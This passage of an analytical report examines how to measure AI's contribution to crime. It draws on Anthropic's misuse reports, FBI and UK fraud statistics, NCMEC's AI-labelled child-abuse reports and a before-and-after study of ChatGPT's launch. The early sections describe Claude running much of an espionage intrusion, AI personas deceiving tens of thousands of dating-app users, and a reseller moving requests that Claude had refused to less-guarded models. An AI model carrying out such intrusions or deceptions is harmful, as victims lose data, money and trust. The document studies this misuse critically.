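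Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November. The company attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and said that Claude had carried out much of an attack on about 30 organisations without substantial human intervention. Many security specialists were unimpressed. One, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, meaning traces such as internet addresses that would help others recognise the attackers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, described a wider complaint that AI's role was unclear. Outsiders could check little of the company's account, and Anthropic gains commercially if people think its model is powerful and its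 monitoring effective.

The company's later publications deal with some of this. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a fuller account of the November case. Claude explored the victims' networks and decided what to probe next, while people chose the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data. The September 2026 report also lists internet addresses and domains for several operations. Such details help outsiders confirm that an attack took place, but they are less useful for working out how it would have gone without Claude.

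That report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which is almost exactly what an uplift study needs to measure. Its evidence is mainly about the speed and scale of the work. Anthropic says that none of the hacking operations depended on an entirely new technique and that AI had changed the economics by taking over labour. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarised this as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". In their 2025 threat reports, OpenAI and Google had similarly described offenders mostly using AI to do familiar work faster. Most of these uses would rate as time-saving.

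Saving time can still add a lot of crime. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to play fictitious people on more than 20 dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which shows what it could have used instead of Claude. If one worker could write 1,000 messages a day (an invented but generous figure), replacing Claude would have taken about 170 workers. The studio might have hired them, or it might have run a much smaller scheme because their wages would have exceeded its income. In the second case, Claude could have been necessary for most of the harm, although the studio could have deceived some people without it. Anthropic's account gives the numbers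 of users and messages but no estimate of how much money users lost.

A case is harder to rate when nobody knows how skilled the offender was. In spring 2026 one French-speaking hacker pursued 42 political organisations, media outlets and related targets, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic says that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That may be right, but the company is inferring it from the amount of work done. Without AI, a good programmer might have broken into three or four of the 14, and a beginner into none. Investigators used to judge skill from the quality of an attack, but Anthropic says this is no longer a reliable guide.

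Other offenders have a history that could serve as a baseline. The September report also covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts followed by extortion. They used AI agents to search for stolen passwords and copy data. In one case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's systems in about three hours. Anthropic acknowledges that criminals did this kind of work before AI. Researchers could compare the group's monthly victim count before and after it adopted agents, though its membership may have changed.

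The reports also contain direct evidence on the substitution of one model for another, which matters when the baseline includes rival models. One reseller gave virologists in a blocked region access to Claude, and later used models with looser safeguards for the requests that Claude refused. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies to its workers, and a third model to edit pictures. Williams and colleagues suspected that offenders gain something from combining models, and the studio is a clear example. Withdrawing Claude would have removed the model that the studio used for most of the conversation, but the studio could have tried to replace it with another.

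In one of the biology cases, a researcher planning work on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, because the company's filters blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged the uplift "limited" and described the help as mainly clerical, but it had a stake in showing that its filters worked. The case still illustrates that one company's models can provide very different uplift, so a report that someone used "Claude" or "ChatGPT" leaves out important information if it doesn't specify the model.

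### Who is missing from the record

Chance plays a large part in which cases become public. Prosecutors say police caught Anderegg only because Instagram reported messages from a single day. Nelson described his business to an undercover officer. Tokyo police found Hayashi's virus while investigating him for using a forged identity document to get a SIM card. More careful offenders may never appear in court, and offenders who run open-weight models on their own computers do not appear in any developer's logs.

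An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people commit one type of crime in a year. Half use no AI, 300 use one company's hosted model, and 200 run open-weight models. Without AI, 40 of the hosted model's users and 60 of the open-weight users could not have committed the crime. These 100 people tend to be beginners, so police catch 10 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else. The company detects half of the 40 who depend on its model, because they use it at every step, but only a tenth of its other 260 criminal users. It then publishes the five most striking cases.

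| Group | Offenders | AI was necessary | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who committed the crime | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| People the police caught | 37 | 10 | 27% |
| Users of open-weight models | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Users of the hosted model | 300 | 40 | 13% |
| Accounts the company banned | 46 | 20 | 43% |
| Cases the company published | 5 | 5 | 100% |

Nine in ten offenders could have managed without AI, but someone who read only the published cases would think the crime always required it. They would also miss the 60 people who depended on open-weight models. Developers' reports can therefore exaggerate how often AI is necessary while undercounting the crimes that needed it. Other assumptions would produce different errors. For instance, if beginners were more cautious than experienced offenders, court cases would understate AI's importance.

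Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. The broader study by Guru and colleagues, who work at the company, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out banned accounts that lacked enough detail for the researchers to classify what the user had done. Of the users studied, 69 per cent had sought help with developing tools for attacks. Only 6.5 per cent had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, which suggests that most used it to prepare.

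The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. Suppose the company in the invented example learns to detect three quarters of the users who depend on its model instead of half. Their share of banned accounts rises from 43 to 54 per cent, although no user's behaviour has changed. The real figures therefore can't show how much of the increase came from changes in offenders' behaviour and how much from Anthropic's monitoring.

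The risk score is also limited as a measure of uplift. Up to 35 of its 100 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, another 35 how well the model and its interface could support the harm, and 30 the actual or possible impact. An expert who hardly needed Claude could therefore outscore a beginner who could have done nothing without it. Removing the points for skill barely changed the ranking of accounts. But the score is based on how people used Claude, so it cannot show what they could achieve with other tools, and the researchers had no information on that.

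### What a case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a kind of misuse never happens. The trial by Gressel and colleagues found that an AI could win volunteers' trust over a week of messages. The dating apps showed that a business could do something similar with thousands of people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, which is evidence that the method also works outside a laboratory.

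Cases also suggest what researchers should measure. If AI mostly lets existing groups handle more victims, as in the dating operation, the number of victims per group should rise. If it draws in people like Hayashi, there should be more first-time offenders, many of them unsuccessful. The Palm Springs bombing is a reason to look at the supply of materials, which may be what limits such attacks.

Occasionally a case might identify someone who could not have committed the crime without the model. The evidence would have to show that the offender lacked the relevant skill, had no accomplice or ready-made tool, and made no progress before getting access to the model. A failed attempt without AI, followed by a successful one with it, would be especially persuasive. Investigators already collect much of this evidence to prove intent or to argue about sentencing, so researchers could often assess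 it without new powers. None of the five cases in the table meets all three conditions on the public record.

A case that met this standard would count as one crime that would not have happened without AI. Attributing it to a single company's release would also require evidence that the offender could not have used a rival's model, such as a record of trying one and failing. Ten such frauds would prove that AI had made at least ten frauds possible, but total fraud could still have fallen if banks had used the same models to stop 30 others. Few of those prevented frauds would appear in court files.

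## Crime and fraud statistics

Individual cases can't show whether a release changed the total amount of crime. Researchers look for that change in counts kept by police, charities and banks. Some of these organisations now separately count AI-labelled reports, which are crime reports that a victim, company or official has marked as involving AI, whatever part the AI played. These counts are a poor basis for estimating uplift, even though they look like direct measurements of AI crime. Older totals without an AI label are often more informative.

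### How a crime becomes a statistic

A crime can be counted in the statistics only if somebody notices it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were putting money into fake cryptocurrency investments, and 78 per cent of them did not know it was a scam, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

Many victims who notice the crime never report it to the authorities. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, a household survey, covers both reported and unreported crimes. Its estimate for the year ending March 2025 was 4.2 million frauds. Action Fraud, the police reporting service at the time, recorded 299,046, about one for every fourteen in the survey estimate. Both figures come from a bulletin by Britain's statistics office, the ONS.

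A crime may then be labelled as involving AI because a victim mentions AI in a complaint, a company ticks a box on a form, or an official decides so after examining the evidence. Fraud victims often have little basis for judging whether AI was used. In 79 per cent of the frauds in the survey, the victim had no contact with the offender, and so heard no voice and read no message that might have revealed AI.

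Finally, the total depends on the rules of the organisation that counts the reports. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts cards and accounts, so a person who loses money from two cards counts as two cases. Rules and systems also change. In December 2025 a new police service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud. In the year to June 2026, UK Finance's referrals to the national system rose by 79 per cent to around a million, which the ONS attributes mainly to increased engagement with UK Finance's members. A researcher who did not know this could mistake the rise for a large increase in fraud.

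### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, collects complaints about online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. IC3 counted 22,364 complaints labelled as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, out of a total of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses. These made up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. Their average loss was about $39,900, compared with $20,700 for all complaints.

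| Type of crime | AI-labelled complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-labelled losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
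| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

The averages might suggest that AI nearly doubles what a fraudster can steal from each victim. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud costs about $118,500 per complaint, and everything else averages about $13,100. Investment fraud makes up 19 per cent of AI-labelled complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. If AI-labelled complaints had this mix, but the ordinary average loss for each group, they would come to about $33,600 each. The mix thus explains about two thirds of the gap between $20,700 and $39,900. (The split is approximate, because the crime types in the FBI's AI breakdown add up to only 13,496 complaints, leaving 8,868 with no type listed.)

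The remaining third could arise because AI makes a given fraud more lucrative, or because people who lose large sums write longer complaints, think harder about how the fraudster fooled them, and so mention AI more often.

The FBI defines an AI-related complaint as one in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This definition is broad enough to cover a complaint about a fake fund that promised to pick shares using AI, even if the fraudster never used a model. That may partly explain why investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of AI-labelled losses. Victims can also suspect AI wrongly, for instance when a caller's voice sounds odd on a bad line. The FBI points out that people have manipulated video and audio for decades.

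Many other victims do not realise that AI was used. Hao and colleagues estimated that AI was writing at least 14 per cent of business email compromise messages by April 2025, but only 0.5 per cent of complaints about that crime in 2025 carried the AI label. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study covered emails that a filter had caught, while complaints to the FBI mostly concern attempts that reached somebody. Still, a well-written email does not show whether a person or AI wrote it, so victims probably miss most AI-written text.

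The SecureWorld article *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", on the grounds that victims report only the AI they recognise. The FBI similarly compares the $632 million of AI-labelled investment losses with the $8.6 billion lost to all investment fraud, and takes the gap as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be just as large if most investment fraudsters had not used AI.

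The true AI-involved loss could be less than $893 million, because some of the labels are probably wrong. The uplift, meaning the losses that would not have happened without AI, could be lower or higher than that figure. Suppose that three quarters of the labelled losses, or $670 million, involved AI, and that a fifth of those would not have happened without it. The uplift within the labelled complaints is then $134 million. If victims recognised AI in only a tenth of the losses that involved it, the AI-involved loss is $6.7 billion and the uplift, at the same one fifth, is $1.34 billion. Both results are consistent with the published figure, though they differ by a factor of ten. These rates are invented and could be far off, and nobody has measured the real ones.

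The FBI also did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can say whether AI-labelled complaints rose in 2025. When the figures for 2026 come out, any increase will partly reflect greater awareness of AI scams among victims and analysts.

### How Amazon's training data became an AI crime wave

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is an American non-profit that runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

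In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first six months of the year. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them. The article's headline said that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet, and a press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had proliferated. The numbers seem to show a sharp rise in AI-made abuse images, and the public understood them that way for half a year.

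In January 2026 Bloomberg News found that Amazon's reports came from checks on data the company had collected to train its AI models. The Star ran the investigation in Malaysia as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data*. Software compared files in the data with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images of real children. Amazon removed the matching files before training and reported them. A company spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had set the matching loosely to avoid missing anything, which produced "a high percentage of false positives".

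At least 78 per cent of the AI-related reports in that half-year therefore involved no AI-made image, and an unknown number involved no abuse material. The pictures that were genuine matches would have existed even if nobody had released an image generator.

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traced the confusion to the reporting form, which had one checkbox marked "Generative AI". She and her Stanford colleagues had learned from interviews with AI companies and NCMEC for an earlier study that companies ticked the box for different reasons. Some used it for AI-made images, and others for text requests, attempts to upload known abuse material to an AI tool, or material in training data. A company could explain its reason in a free-text box, but one that files hundreds of thousands of automated reports may not do so. Pfefferkorn argued that NCMEC had known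 about the ambiguity for about a year and should correct the public misunderstanding and change the form.

NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to make its reporting system clearer and more detailed, but that no form can guarantee good information because companies decide what to put in their reports. Amazon's reports had not included the file or its hash, and NCMEC had learned about the false positives only the week before. Pfefferkorn accepted that Amazon deserved much of the blame but wondered why NCMEC had not got an explanation sooner. The reply is a fair defence of the form, since Amazon could have explained its reports in the free-text box, but a weaker defence of publishing the total without a warning.

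NCMEC has since published a breakdown for the whole of 2025.

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they found in training data, apart from Amazon's reports | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file with a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
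| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no text prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | More than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | More than 133,000 |

About one report in 200 clearly concerned a user who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a much larger figure, more than 182,000, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" it. That figure matches the sum of the 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 reports, so most of the reports it counts do not include a prompt showing what the user wanted.

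Reports of people uploading existing abuse images to an AI service are hard to interpret as evidence that the service enabled more crime, because those people already had the images and had already committed a crime by possessing them. Such a report may mean that companies now also catch these people through AI services. It may also mean that someone was trying to turn one abuse image into many, which would be new harm. Better information about what the person asked for and what the service produced would distinguish these possibilities.

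Pfefferkorn concluded from Bloomberg's findings that there were very few reports of AI-generated CSAM, which she called good news. That was a sensible correction to the headlines, but offenders could still be making many images. No company monitors someone who runs an open-weight generator at home, and one report can cover a single file or a collection as large as the one on Steven Anderegg's laptop.

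Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000, about fourteen times as many. The single checkbox thus produced these omissions as well as false labels on reports that contained no AI-made images.

The staff count is the better guide to how much AI-made material reaches NCMEC, though staff may have mistaken some realistic images for photographs. That count is small compared with the 61.8 million files of all kinds that companies sent in 2025 alone. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM. Investigators can identify only some of the children, but this figure counts people harmed rather than reports or files.

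Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get abuse material taken down, avoid the checkbox problem by looking at the material themselves and judging whether it is criminal and whether AI made it. This prevents training-data matches from being counted as new images, but the count depends on where the analysts look. If they spend more hours on a forum where people share AI images, the count will rise even if offenders make no more than before.

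### Totals that need no label

Researchers can also look at whether total crime rose, without relying on labels that say whether AI was involved. If generative AI had greatly increased fraud, the increase should appear in the total, which includes crimes in which AI's role was hidden. The total also leaves out crimes that banks used AI to prevent.

Since ChatGPT launched so late in 2022, that year is a reasonable starting point.

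| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment fraud, total losses | £1,212 million | £1,280 million | +6% |
| UK losses from payments that victims made themselves | £485 million | £576 million | +19% |
| UK losses from payments that victims did not authorise | £727 million | £703 million | −3% |
| Losses in complaints to the FBI | $10.3 billion | $20.9 billion | +103% |

UK Finance's figures come from its members' records of confirmed losses, so they depend less on whether victims contact the police. Total losses in 2025 were still below their 2021 peak of £1,314 million, before adjusting for inflation. The number of cases rose much faster than losses, from 3.0 million to 4.1 million, as criminals took smaller sums from more cards.

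AI should help criminals most with authorised push payment fraud, where a fraudster persuades the victim to send the money. Losses from it rose by 19 per cent in 2025. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reported that UK Finance linked the rise to AI, which it said had created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. UK Finance does not label cases by whether AI was used, so its data cannot directly confirm or refute this link, but they do show which kinds of deception grew.

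Losses from impersonating a bank or the police were £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. Losses from impersonating other organisations and people, and from fake invoices and changed payment details, were also the lowest since 2020, and losses from posing as a chief executive were the lowest since 2021. Cloned voices and polished emails seem most useful for these kinds of fraud. Investment, romance, purchase and advance fee scams all reached record highs, and investment scams alone cost £221.5 million.

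AI may have helped impersonators even though impersonation losses fell, and the losses might have fallen further without it. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and warn customers during the payment. These defences work well against somebody who diverts a payment but poorly against a romance scammer, because the victim wants to pay the scammer. Still, anyone who attributes the whole rise in investment scams to AI has to explain why losses fell for frauds that AI should have helped at least as much.

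British payment fraud losses totalled £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised push payment losses rose by 22 per cent to £316 million and cases by 25 per cent, while unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent. If losses in the second half of the year match those in the first, the annual total will slightly exceed the 2021 peak in cash terms.

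### What the survey adds

The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes frauds that victims never reported to their bank or the police, and new recording systems do not affect it. Its estimate was about 3.4 million frauds in the year ending March 2017, 3.2 million in the year ending March 2024, and 4.2 million a year later. The latest estimate, for the year ending June 2026, is 4.5 million, up 11 per cent in a year.

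A rise that starts more than a year after ChatGPT's launch could reflect slow adoption by offenders. But the latest increase came from bank and credit account fraud, which grew by 13 per cent to 2.8 million incidents. In the survey for the year ending March 2025, victims had no contact with the offender in 90 per cent of cases of this kind. AI may still have helped criminals obtain the card details. UK Finance believes that criminals often trick people into giving up the one-time passcodes that protect their cards, and a chatbot could plausibly help with that.

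The survey's figures on hacking and viruses, which British statisticians call computer misuse, are harder to explain by AI. There were about 1.8 million incidents in the year ending March 2017. The figure fell 32 per cent to 692,000 in the year ending March 2025 and has since risen to 817,000, still 54 per cent below the 2017 level. The latest survey covers crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, so very few of them could have involved the more capable hacking models of April 2026.

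The survey counts incidents, most of which are small. Of the frauds that cost the victim money in the year ending March 2025, 70 per cent cost less than £250 and only 1 per cent cost £10,000 or more. A tool that made the largest frauds twice as common could greatly increase total losses while hardly changing the number of incidents. The survey also leaves out businesses and people in care homes, whom fraudsters have good reason to target.

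### Why American losses doubled

Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, which fits a large uplift better than the British figures do. But losses were already growing quickly, by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They then grew by 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. In dollars, the increases in 2024 and 2025 were the largest on record, at more than $4 billion each. Whether growth sped up or slowed down depends on whether it is measured in dollars or percentages, and neither measure shows what losses would have been without AI.

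About half of the increase since 2023 came from investment fraud. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. The losses would look the same whether such an organisation grew by using AI or by trafficking more people. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, put investment scam losses at a similar $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. That figure also depends on victims' reports, and some victims may have reported to both agencies, so it adds little independent evidence about the trend.

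Losses from business email compromise changed far less. They were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, a rise of about 3 per cent over the two years. This is the crime most often linked to fluent AI emails and AI impersonations of executives, and Hao and colleagues found that AI wrote a growing share of its messages over much of this period. The simplest reading is that AI replaced some human writing without adding much to losses, though better defences could have offset losses that AI did add.

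Changes in reporting complicate all of these comparisons. HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, so the total rose by 17 per cent in 2025. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Criminals are unlikely to have increased their attacks on older people seventeenfold while phishing complaints overall fell by a third. A change in how people fill in the form or how analysts classify complaints seems a better explanation.

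### How large an uplift the totals could hide

The British loss figures allow a rough check on large claims. If generative AI had doubled payment fraud, losses in 2025 would have been about £640 million without it, a fall of almost half in three years. Better defences could in principle have achieved this, but losses have not come close to falling that fast since 2020. Anyone who claims a doubling ought to show which defences would have caused such a fall.

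If AI had raised losses by 10 per cent, losses without it would have been about £1,163 million, very close to the actual figure for 2023. Total losses have risen or fallen by between 4 and 9 per cent every year since 2020, so an effect of this size could easily go unnoticed, even though it would amount to £116 million a year in Britain.

The totals are therefore evidence against a doubling of British payment fraud by 2025, but they provide very little evidence about smaller effects. They also can't rule out a large effect on American investment fraud, or one that began in 2026. Economists have tried to get better estimates by running regressions on crime reports from around ChatGPT's launch. These regressions need a more careful estimate of the trend than the annual figures allow.

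The same check does not work for CSAM. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, but the total depends heavily on what companies must report and how hard they look. After a 2024 law required them to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, reports in those categories rose by 158 and 323 per cent respectively in 2025. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews only people aged 16 and over, and any survey of victims would miss those who do not know that somebody has made sexual images of them. Researchers therefore depend on labels more for CSAM than for fraud, so the quality of the labels matters more.

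### Forms that would make the numbers usable

Pfefferkorn's main proposal is to replace the CyberTipline's single checkbox with options that specify the AI's role. NCMEC's own categories for 2025 would be a good start. Companies could then specify whether they were reporting a known image in training data, an uploaded file, a text request or a finished AI image, so nobody would have to guess later. She also noted that the form has no specific field for the details of a hash match. Such a field would make it clear when a report concerned an existing image.

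Companies could leave the new fields blank, as NCMEC's reply implied, and US law does not require this much detail. Public criticism may persuade them to provide it. NCMEC named Amazon among the companies whose reports lacked basic information in 2025, and saw significant improvements from Amazon in early 2026.

The FBI could ask every complainant whether the offender used AI and what makes them think so, with "don't know" as a possible answer. At present, a complaint that doesn't mention AI may come from a victim who is sure no AI was involved or from one who never considered it. The form should also separate AI that the offender used from AI that the offender pretended to sell, which might considerably change the figure for investment fraud.

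Even with better questions, some complaints would be mislabelled, and an audit could measure how many. Analysts would draw random samples of labelled and unlabelled complaints and investigate each one more thoroughly, using the messages, recordings and payment records. Suppose they found that 80 per cent of labelled complaints and 5 per cent of unlabelled ones involved AI. The number of AI-involved complaints in 2025 would then be about 67,000 instead of 22,364, and some 49,000 of them would have no label. An audit that examined only labelled complaints would miss nearly three quarters of the cases. If the auditors also rated the AI's role, from incidental to apparently necessary, they could begin to estimate how much of the loss depended on AI.

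When an agency changes its reporting form, it should run the old and new versions side by side for several months, randomly assigning half of the people reporting to each. The difference between the two groups would show how much of any jump in reports comes from the form. Without this overlap, the replacement of Action Fraud will make it harder to compare recorded fraud before and after December 2025.

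Forms should record when the offender first made contact as well as when the victim reported the crime. UK Finance logs a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of romance and investment scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded. A scam that began in early 2022 and was confirmed in 2025 counts as a 2025 crime, even if the offender won the victim's trust before ChatGPT existed.

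## Before-and-after studies of a public launch

Annual totals are too coarse to show whether crime changed when a model came out. With weekly counts, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and treats the difference between that projection and the actual counts as the event's effect. Public health researchers often use this method to evaluate programmes they could not test in a randomised trial.

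The usual equation is

Y = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × launch + β₃ × time since launch + ε

Y is the number of reports in a given week. "Time" is the number of weeks since the data began. "Launch" is 0 before the launch and 1 after it. "Time since launch" stays at 0 until the launch and then counts the weeks. A computer finds the values of β that fit the data best:

- **β₀** is the level at the start of the data.
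- **β₁** is the weekly rise or fall before the launch.
- **β₂** is the sudden jump at the launch.
- **β₃** is the change in the weekly trend after the launch, so the new trend is β₁ + β₃.
- **ε** is the error, the part of each week's count that the line misses.

The counterfactual is the old line, β₀ + β₁ × time, continued past the launch. The estimated effect starts at β₂ and changes by β₃ every week. Suppose a site receives 1,000 reports a week at the start, and the number grows by 10 a week. A launch in week 50 adds an immediate jump of 200 and raises the weekly growth from 10 to 15. In week 70 the old line would have reached 1,700 and the actual count is 2,000, so the estimated effect is 300 reports a week.

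The figure from the equation is the effect of the launch only if the old trend would have continued without the launch, nothing else changed the count at about the same time, and people kept counting in the same way.

### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied the equation to two websites that collect reports of online abuse, with ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 as the break. AbuseIPDB lists IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) that users have reported for spam, hacking attempts and similar activity. The site publishes only the latest 30 days of data, so the researchers used the Internet Archive to recover older figures, obtaining 464 million reported addresses from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and the researchers used 281,115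 of these from January 2021 to October 2023.

The table gives their estimates in reports per week, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (β₀) | 3,931,000 (3,580,000 to 4,290,000) | 529 (360 to 698) |
| Weekly trend before launch (β₁) | +14,110 (−454 to +28,700) | +4.2 (+1.3 to +7.2) |
| Jump at launch (β₂) | +1,120,000 (+625,000 to +1,610,000) | +722 (+416 to +1,028) |
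| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670 (−35,300 to +1,961) | +10.2 (+0.3 to +20.1) |
| Jump, robustness check | +1,120,000 (+518,000 to +1,720,000) | +700 (+58 to +1,342) |
| Change in weekly trend, robustness check | −16,670 (−56,600 to +23,200) | +13.6 (−10.2 to +37.4) |

By the end of November 2022, the pre-launch trend had reached about 4.6 million reports a week on AbuseIPDB and 950 on Chainabuse. The jumps were therefore about a quarter of that level on AbuseIPDB and about three quarters on Chainabuse.

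After the jump, AbuseIPDB's trend changed from a rise of 14,110 a week to a fall of 2,560, so the gap between the actual count and the projection shrank from 1.12 million to about 330,000 by the end of October 2023. At that rate, the gap would have closed 67 weeks after the launch. Luu and Samuel call the decline trivial compared with the jump, and its confidence interval includes zero. They suggest that it happened because people had become more aware of AI scams and security software had improved. On Chainabuse, by contrast, the gap widened from 722 reports a week to about 1,180.

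In weekly data, a busy week tends to follow another busy week. As a robustness check, Luu and Samuel refitted both series with an ARIMA model, which allows for this. They estimated that about 60 per cent of one week's deviation from the line carried over into the next. By a standard approximation, AbuseIPDB's 95 weeks then contain about as much information as 24 independent ones. The jump on AbuseIPDB remained clear. For Chainabuse, where the researchers also controlled for the price of Bitcoin, the interval for the jump widened to range from almost nothing to more than a doubling. The faster growth after the launch was no longer statistically significant, although the researchers rely on it when they contrast the two kinds of crime.

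With errors that large, the Chainabuse analysis would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a jump only if it were at least about 920 reports a week, nearly as many as the site was receiving in total. For AbuseIPDB, the jump would have to be at least about 860,000, or 19 per cent of the level before launch.

The Chainabuse figures are also inconsistent. A fitted line of this kind should give the same total as the data. AbuseIPDB's roughly does, but Chainabuse's gives only about 163,000 reports over the period, 118,000 fewer than the data, and the paper does not explain the difference.

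### Other reasons for the jumps

A website that collects reports from volunteers and automated systems can receive more reports without any increase in crime. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so one large company could add many addresses at once. Luu and Samuel noticed that the weekly counts varied more after the launch, which a few large new contributors would also cause. Reports to Chainabuse could likewise have increased because more victims had heard of it.

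It is also unclear how much of the activity AbuseIPDB counts is crime. Luu and Samuel expected AI to increase several activities, including web scraping (the automated copying of web pages), which they describe as benign. A company scraping pages to train its own chatbot could have raised the count without committing any of the crimes at issue.

The collapse of FTX is an obvious rival explanation for the rise in Chainabuse reports. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, 19 days before ChatGPT's launch. Its customers lost access to their money, which made them natural targets for fraudsters offering to recover it. Other cryptocurrency owners had a new reason to be suspicious and report what they saw. The paper does not mention FTX. It controls for the price of Bitcoin, but the price is a poor measure of how many people were looking for lost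 money. In the fitted model, a $5,000 fall in the price is associated with only about 33 extra reports a week.

FTX would not explain a jump in reports of malicious IP addresses. The jumps at two unrelated sites at about the same time are the study's best evidence that something larger had changed. But the AbuseIPDB data begin in January 2022, so the only December they contain comes just after the launch. If attacks or reports usually increase around the end of the year, the equation would include that increase in ChatGPT's estimated effect.

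The speed of the change is also suspicious. Offenders take time to adopt a new tool, and in some of the fraud communities on Dread nobody mentioned AI for more than a year. Hao and colleagues found that the share of spam written by AI rose steadily after the launch, with no sudden jump. The equation itself may make a gradual change look sudden. If reports had climbed gradually for three months and then levelled off, the fitted line would show an immediate jump of roughly half the eventual size, followed by a rising trend. This could explain the Chainabuse estimates. The AbuseIPDB estimates show a large jump that fades, which looks much less like gradual adoption.

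### Placebo dates, control series and dose-response

Three further checks would help to separate these explanations, and Luu and Samuel ran none of them.

For a placebo test, researchers pretend the launch happened on an earlier date and run the same analysis on the weeks before the real launch. If many false dates produce jumps as large as the real one, such jumps are common in the series and the launch isn't needed to explain the real one. Chainabuse has about 100 weeks of data before ChatGPT, enough to try dozens of dates. AbuseIPDB has only 48, so few false dates would leave enough weeks on both sides. Even with more data, a placebo test could not separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of FTX's collapse, because the two events were less than three weeks apart.

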